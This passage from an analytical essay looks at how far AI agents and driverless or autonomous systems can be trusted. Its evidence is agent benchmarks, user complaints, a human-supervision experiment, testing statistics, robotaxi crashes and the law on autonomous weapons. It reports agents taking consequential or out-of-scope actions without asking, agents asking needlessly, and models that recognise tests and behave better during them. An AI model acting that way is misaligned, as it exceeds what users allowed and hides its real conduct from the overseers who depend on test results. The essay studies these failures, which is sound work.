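Asking first again relies on judgement at the moment of action. The agent can work freely until it reaches a doubtful case and then ask its principal, who knows what her files are for. Dana's agent did better on average by asking about the photographs even when it was 90 per cent sure of the answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the principal. But an agent has to recognise that a case is doubtful before it can ask, and a sceptic will say that this requires the judgement it lacks.

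*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In 48 pairs, the two scenarios were meant to differ in only one respect: whether the user had requested the action, whether anyone could undo it, how much was at stake, or who would see the result. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. The proposed action in one scenario is to move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and in the other it is to delete the image permanently.

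Three computer-science students said what they thought the agent should do, and the models gave the same answer as the majority in 51 to 73 per cent of scenarios. Pochampally then wrote a crude rule that chose its answer by looking for certain words, such as risky-sounding ones. It agreed with the students 69 per cent of the time, more often than eight of the ten models, but the rule's decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs. The models' behaviour changed in the expected direction in 46 to 71 per cent of pairs, so they were responding to more than a few alarming words. But the model that agreed with the students most often, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did not become less willing to act in any of the 12 pairs where the stakes went up.

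Every model was at least 78 percentage points less likely to take an action when the user hadn't requested it. But in eight of the 12 unrequested cases, most of the students would still have let the agent act. The results for stakes and reversibility are less certain because 13 of those 24 pairs also differed in some other way.

In all of these judgements, someone else had proposed the action. Pochampally also turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out themselves with simulated tools. The models could always ask the user a question, but every model asked less often than it had recommended asking in its judgements. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 per cent of its judgements but ended only 4.2 per cent of its tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40 and 6.7 per cent.

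The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear. In the tasks, nobody showed the model a proposed action or mentioned permission. A model might have had less reason to ask if it chose a milder action, but that can't explain most of the drop. The models used the proposed tool in 60 to 84 per cent of runs, and two reviewers judged that about 95 per cent of a sample of those calls did what the scenario had proposed. As in other experiments, a model may recognise a problem when someone points to it but fail to act on it while working.

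The gap may not exist when the user has written down when to ask. Three of the models were given explicit rules and decided correctly at least 97 per cent of the time, and their only errors were six unnecessary questions. However, whoever wrote the rules had already decided which cases were doubtful, and an agent can follow a rule only while the rule is in its context.

The model also has to ask a question that the user's answer will settle. When a model asked only for permission and Pochampally's software replied "Yes, go ahead with that action", the model acted in 117 of 120 cases. When the model had asked about timing, it acted after the same reply only a third of the time.

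### Asking too little and asking too much

Users' accounts also suggest that agents ask too rarely before acting. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI and used a language model to find descriptions of agents departing from what their users expected. They sorted 6,623 such failures into 23 categories. Users complained 276 times that an agent had taken a consequential action without asking and 81 times that it had asked needlessly. Another 498 complaints were about agents doing things outside the task.

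Mittal and colleagues warn that these counts don't measure how often each failure happens. People are more likely to post about a lost database than about a pointless question, and most of the posts came from communities interested in coding or in running their own models. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, about 15 of whom rated each type of failure. Users gave needless asking an average severity of 1.9 out of 5, one of the lowest scores, but considered acting without asking both serious and hard to notice. A ratio of more than three to one on Reddit could therefore arise even if needless questions were as common as acting without asking.

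Pochampally's results give some independent support. When judging proposed actions, nine of the ten models had a higher rate of acting where the students would have held back than of holding back where the students would have acted. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 55 and 19 per cent. But there were only three students, and they often disagreed with one another about when to ask.

### What people approve

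Asking first also fails if the principal says yes without much thought. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss automation bias, people's tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, as a weakness of human review. If Dana has approved forty sensible requests in a row, she may approve the next one without reading it.

Yan's main experiment, in August 2026, tested how well people supervise an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions it attempted, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or rejected every action. For the second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, and participants decided only on the 10 it referred to them, including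 all 7 that went too far. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Decided on every action | Model reviewed first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about them | 40% | 46% | 67% |
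| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. The difference from people who decided on everything was statistically reliable, but the difference from the group with a model reviewer could be due to chance after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so few of the rules settled anything in advance. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. The few "never" rules blocked 31 excessive actions, but also 11 actions that the tasks required.

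The number of requests can't fully explain these approvals. People who set rules received fewer requests than people who decided on everything, yet they approved a larger share of the excessive ones. They also spent about nine seconds on each request, long enough to read a short description. Setting the rules may have made them feel that the risky cases were already under control, though the experiment didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

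Not every approval was a mistake. All 31 participants whose rules led the assistant to ask about phoning the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and many people would be glad of the call. A principal who approves an action authorises it, even if it goes beyond her original request. Approvals are more troubling when participants had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take the action. Their "ask" rules brought 56 of these actions back to them, and they approved 24. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, but such approvals are a poor safeguard if the earlier answer was the considered one.

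The simulation used no real money or messages, so people may have been more careless than they would be with their own. On the other hand, Yan wrote accurate descriptions of every action. A principal who knows about an action only from the agent's description can easily miss whatever the agent missed, and both then fail together, like the drone's two cameras. Yan suggests that an agent could learn narrower rules from repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient, and could briefly delay reversible actions so the user has time to cancel.

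### How much testing could replace insight

An agent with a long enough clean record might be safe to use even if nobody knows whether it understands anything. Suppose it fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. It will get through all of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

because with any higher failure rate a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n when n is large. To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total, with no second failure.

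This is feasible for a software agent. If each trial takes ten minutes, 200 copies running at once can complete 30,000 trials in about 25 hours. Rarer and graver failures would take far too long to test for. Aviation regulators expect a fault that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such a fault, or more than 340,000 years with a single aircraft. For the same reason, accident-free test drives provide little evidence about fatal road accidents.

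A clean record is also less reassuring about the future than it seems. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that n hours without failure give only about even odds of another n. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of getting through m more hours without failure is n/(n + m), which is one half when m equals n. A company that tests an agent for 30,000 hours and then runs 1,000 copies will accumulate another 30,000 hours in just 30.

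Engineers don't rely only on test records for a lift's brake, because they also know how it grips the rail and what would make it slip. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing is never enough for a critical system without this kind of knowledge. That standard is too strict for less serious failures. If an agent's worst mistake is to misfile a document that can be restored, 30,000 clean trials may be enough assurance, provided the trials resemble the work it will do.

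Repeating the same tests adds much less than the formula implies. If an agent's behaviour depends mostly on the situation, running 300 scenarios 100 times each is closer to 300 independent trials than to 30,000. A new version of the model may also behave differently, so the previous version's record doesn't automatically apply to it.

Tests can badly underestimate how often an agent fails if they differ from real use. Suppose an agent that tidies folders makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of shared folders and never in private ones. If one test folder in 1,000 is shared, the agent fails once in 50,000 trials on average and has a 55 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A company where one folder in 20 is shared would see one serious mistake per 1,000 tasks on average, which is ten times the rate that 30,000 trials without a failure would appear to rule out.

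The calculation fails in a similar way if a system recognises tests and behaves better in them. Some models suspect they are being tested, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Lynch and colleagues' fictional company. If an agent recognises 90 per cent of 30,000 trials and is careful only in those, the remaining 3,000 are the only evidence about its ordinary conduct, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Testers can't make this correction reliably, because an agent may recognise a test without writing that it has. If it recognises every trial, testers can't put a limit on how often it will fail at work, however many trials it passes.

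## Driving and the use of force

Driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, which makes driving the best source of evidence on whether machines can act safely in an open setting. A driver's purpose is mostly settled: reach the destination, obey the law and hit nobody. The hard part is predicting what other people will do, interpreting signals such as a police officer's raised hand, and judging how much an obstacle matters. For example, braking hard to avoid a plastic bag can cause a crash, when driving over it would be harmless.

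Using a weapon that selects its own targets requires further judgements about whom it may lawfully attack and how much harm to bystanders an attack could justify.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. An operator sat behind the wheel, but Uber's software was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

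| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
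| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions and had to start again with no record that the object had moved.

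The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still have predicted the woman's path from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

An attentive driver who was just as unsure what she was could still have known what to do, because something moving steadily from left to right across a road will probably continue. The car was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped in roughly 140 feet even within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking.

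When the software finally recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to guard against false alarms and relied on the operator to step in, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. By the end of that second, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had designed the software to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually in that situation, without braking hard to soften the impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

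The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and the NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for switching off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. In simulations by Volvo, which built the car, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the system might have avoided her less often in reality.

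The crash is poor evidence that statistical learning can't produce understanding, because engineers chose to make the software discard an object's history, and Uber later changed this. It is better evidence for the sceptic's premise about unforeseen cases, because the design didn't properly allow for people crossing roads away from crossings, even though they do so every day.

### The Cruise crash of 2023

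After one of its driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, commissioned reports from a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, which is a reason to trust the reports more where they count against Cruise than where they excuse it.

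On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed against the signal in front of two cars that had just got a green light. One was a self-driving Cruise car with nobody inside, and the other was a Nissan with a human driver. The Cruise software correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, and the car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing that lane. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

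She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could lead to a collision, but it had no step that checked whether one might hit the other. The Nissan struck her at almost 22 miles per hour. The Cruise car, a few feet away, kept its speed and soon lost track of her.

She entered the Cruise car's lane about 21 feet ahead of it, roughly three quarters of a second before it hit her. If the car had braked at that moment, it would have missed her. It sent its braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. One of its front wheels ran over her, and the car stopped.

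The software had recorded a side impact. After such a collision, it was designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the chance of another crash. Here that meant pulling over. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started moving again with the woman underneath and dragged her 20 feet.

Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred "and would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". It would have been enough for the driver to know that the woman had just been in front of the car and was now nowhere in sight. The car had more direct evidence, since a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them.

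It is less clear that in the first part of the accident the car failed to understand something a person would have understood. Cruise's staff called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track someone through such a collision. Exponent found that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved, which implies that others would not. The Nissan's driver did not brake before hitting the woman, and then fled.

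A check that required no understanding ended the dragging. Her body held back one of the wheels, which began to spin, and the software stopped the car because it was not moving as commanded. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A remote operator could perhaps have prevented the dragging, but the remote staff connected only when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before moving again. According to Cruise, California suspended its driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the regulator said the company had not disclosed the dragging.

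### The record since then

Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, is now the largest American operator. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury and 93 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.

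Waymo calculated these figures itself, but the crash data are public and it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. It adjusted the human crash rates to reflect where in each city its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. The comparison excludes freeways. It includes human drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

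None of this seems likely to account for a difference as large as 3 crashes against 58. With only three crashes the exact percentage reduction is uncertain, but allowing for chance, the true reduction is unlikely to be below about 85 per cent. For deaths, even 271 million miles without a single one would only put the upper bound at about 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the average for American roads.

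Waymo's cars have nevertheless repeatedly misread some situations. In the United States, drivers must stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. In late 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly but then drove on while the lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains that the software had determined that the car might be in the bus's way. Waymo had designed the software not to obstruct buses, but the cars began driving on only after an update changed how it predicted what others intended to do.

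The software misjudged both intent and stakes, because the bus was waiting for children, and briefly blocking a bus matters far less than hitting a child. Police issued 12 citations, but there were no collisions, and Waymo updated all 3,067 cars in November 2025. A year later, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the regulator was investigating whether the update had worked, since most of the violations had happened after it.

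Roadworks have been a similar problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. Six drove past signs closing a ramp, and seven drove between cones. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It updated the software in June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars.

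A self-driving car can recognise a hazard and still fail to respond safely. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo cars on faster roads could slow down but fail to stop when they detected a lane that might be too flooded to cross. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* describes the first known case, in April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road.

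The second recall of November 2026 followed a crash on 8 May. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the fullest account, though its publisher, AutoSpies, is a car enthusiasts' site summarising Waymo's filing. The car stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A Reuters report in The Straits Times confirms that something had temporarily blocked the officer from view.

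A person would have known that the order still stood after the officer disappeared behind a lorry. The Uber and Cruise cars made comparable mistakes. The Uber car discarded the woman's past positions, and the Cruise car stopped accounting for a pedestrian it had just been tracking. Yue's agent may also have lost an order that she had never withdrawn, when a summary left it out. In each case, the system apparently stopped acting on a fact because it was missing from the current input, even though it was still true.

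### Whether a better average is enough

Waymo's record is strong evidence that systems made by learning and optimisation can act safely alone in open settings, which the sceptic denies. City streets are full of things nobody planned for, and the cars seriously hurt far fewer people there than human drivers do. Human drivers also misunderstand situations, and they get tired and drunk. Anyone who would keep the cars off city streets because their rare mistakes look stupid has to explain why avoiding those mistakes justifies many more serious injuries.

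The sceptic can reply that Waymo's cars don't drive in a fully open setting or fully on their own. Waymo chooses the cities, none of which gets much snow, and remote staff can help a car in difficulty. When the software couldn't handle roadworks, people removed freeways from its operational design domain. That is a sensible way to run the service, but it means people still judge which situations the cars can handle.

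An average can also hide a serious weakness in rare conditions. Suppose human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles everywhere. A driverless car has 0.01 on ordinary roads, but in roadworks it has 2, ten times the human rate. If roadworks make up one mile in every 1,000, the car's average is

0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 2 ≈ 0.012,

which is still 94 per cent better than the human average. The people working on the road, however, face ten times the danger from each car that passes. Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars are this dangerous in roadworks, but its published average could not rule it out, particularly since the comparison leaves out freeways.

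Errors are also less independent when cars share software. An update can give thousands of cars the same misjudgement of a school bus within weeks, whereas a human driver's misjudgement is limited to that driver. Shared software is also an advantage when a correction succeeds, because the correction reaches all the cars. The average is still a good reason to use the cars in the conditions where Waymo measured it, but a weaker reason to send them into new conditions.

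### What the law of war requires

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out the main rules for attacks in war. Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts much the same basic principles.

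A classifier can sometimes handle distinction, since a warship on the open sea is fairly easy to identify. On land, distinction often depends on what people are doing and why. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A man walking towards a checkpoint with a rifle might be about to attack, about to surrender, or guarding his livestock.

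Proportionality is harder to reduce to classification, because the camera image of the target could be identical for a lawful strike and an unlawful one. Suppose an army wants to destroy an ammunition truck parked beside a bakery, and expects the strike to kill four civilians. If the truck is supplying guns that are shelling a town, a commander might reasonably decide that this harm is not excessive. If the only bridge to those guns has collapsed, destroying the truck achieves very little, and the same four deaths would make the strike unlawful.

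A program could forbid any strike for which

C > kA,

where C is the expected number of civilian deaths, A is the military advantage and k is the number of deaths that one unit of advantage can justify. Software can help to estimate C, and armed forces already use formal methods to do so. But the treaty contains no value for k and no unit for A, which depends on the commander's plans and can change within minutes. As with the penalties for side effects, the formula works only after someone has supplied the judgement about what matters.

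The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in "On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2012) that deciding whether harm is excessive requires human judgement, much like deciding a court case, and that people have a duty not to delegate the authority to kill to an automated process. If he is right, even a weapon whose decisions always matched a good commander's would be unacceptable, because no person would have considered whether those particular people should die.

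The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also holds that the legal duties belong to people and cannot be handed over to a machine. But it places more weight on what people can foresee. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, as well as those designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed human supervision and limits on the types of target, the area and length of time in which the weapons operate, and the situations in which forces use them.

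Michael Schmitt, a scholar of military law, replied to critics of these weapons in 2013 that a commander could make the evaluation beforehand, so the weapon might not have to. The commander could, for example, allow attacks on tanks only in a stretch of desert without civilians, or set a very low limit on expected harm. This works as long as the commander's assumptions remain true. If refugees start crossing the desert after the launch, the weapon has to detect them and recognise that they matter, or somebody has to be able to stop it. The ICRC's limits on time and area are meant to shorten the period over which the assumptions have to hold.

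### The case for better behaviour than soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for such weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that they might eventually obey the law more reliably than soldiers do, though not perfectly. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until someone shoots at it. It can also combine information from many sensors quickly, and it doesn't explain away evidence that conflicts with an earlier identification.

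Arkin supported his low opinion of human conduct with a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating them. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a separate component that would block any attack that broke rules encoded from the law of war.

Arkin's argument about fear is convincing, but it also applies to remotely controlled weapons, whose operators are out of danger too. The rest of his case depends on technology that he expected but did not yet have. Learned systems may not get angry, but the Cruise software misinterpreted a collision even though its cameras had contrary evidence in view. The governor could enforce simple rules, such as never firing within a marked area around a hospital, but to apply proportionality it would need the same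 missing values of k and A. Arkin supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they met the standard he proposed.

### Geneva and the Pentagon

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so one objection can block an agreement. The current negotiating group's task was to draft elements of a possible agreement for a review conference scheduled for November 2026. Its mandate did not specify whether the result would be legally binding, so agreement on a text would not in itself have created a treaty. A draft discussed in 2025 included a ban on weapons that cannot comply with the law and a requirement for human judgement and control suited to the context. Support for action is broad outside that group. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia among the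 three, to hold further consultations.

In February 2026 a similar disagreement arose between the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The department wanted to be free to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in a statement on 26 February. He described partly autonomous weapons as vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones might become necessary for national defence. But he said that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. He said Anthropic had offered to help with research to make the systems more reliable.

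The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on the same day that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, or in mass surveillance, which he said was illegal. He said the department was simply asking for lawful use, and that no company should dictate how it makes operational decisions. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to designate the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic challenged that move in court.

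Better evidence of reliability could remove Amodei's objection, but not Asaro's. Both sides said they did not want Claude to run fully autonomous weapons at that time, but they disagreed about who should set the limit. A promise to act lawfully doesn't settle that, because American law contains no general ban on such weapons. The department's directive requires commanders to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each target, and the department can rewrite it. An elected government has a strong claim to decide how its armed forces operate, but a developer may know more about where its model fails, and anyone who sets limits without that knowledge could easily get them wrong.

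### Why a weapon's record would be harder to read

In both fields, people can make a system safer by restricting where it operates and by watching for conditions they didn't expect. When a car's software is uncertain about a situation, the car can often slow down and stop. A weapon can hold its fire in that case, which protects civilians but may lead to the deaths of the soldiers it is supposed to defend.

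Most road users want to avoid a collision, and they help a self-driving car do so by braking or moving aside. An enemy has good reason to find and exploit errors in a weapon's software, by disguising a military lorry as an ambulance or by making civilian vehicles look like targets. Trials would therefore be a much weaker guide to how a weapon performs in war than to how a car performs on the road, because conditions in war change partly in response to the weapon.

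Researchers also have no wartime data comparable to Waymo's 271 million miles of driving. Driverless cars make the same kinds of journey every day, and companies must report their crashes to the authorities. Armed forces seldom publish comparable records, and nobody may ever establish whether some of the dead were civilians or combatants.

Even with complete records, bad results would be harder to count for weapons than for cars. A crash that seriously injures someone is a bad result whether or not the car understood the situation. A weapon is supposed to cause harm, so the number of people it killed doesn't show how often it went wrong. Investigators would have to decide for each strike whether the civilian deaths were excessive given what the attacker could have known, and reasonable commanders sometimes disagree about that.
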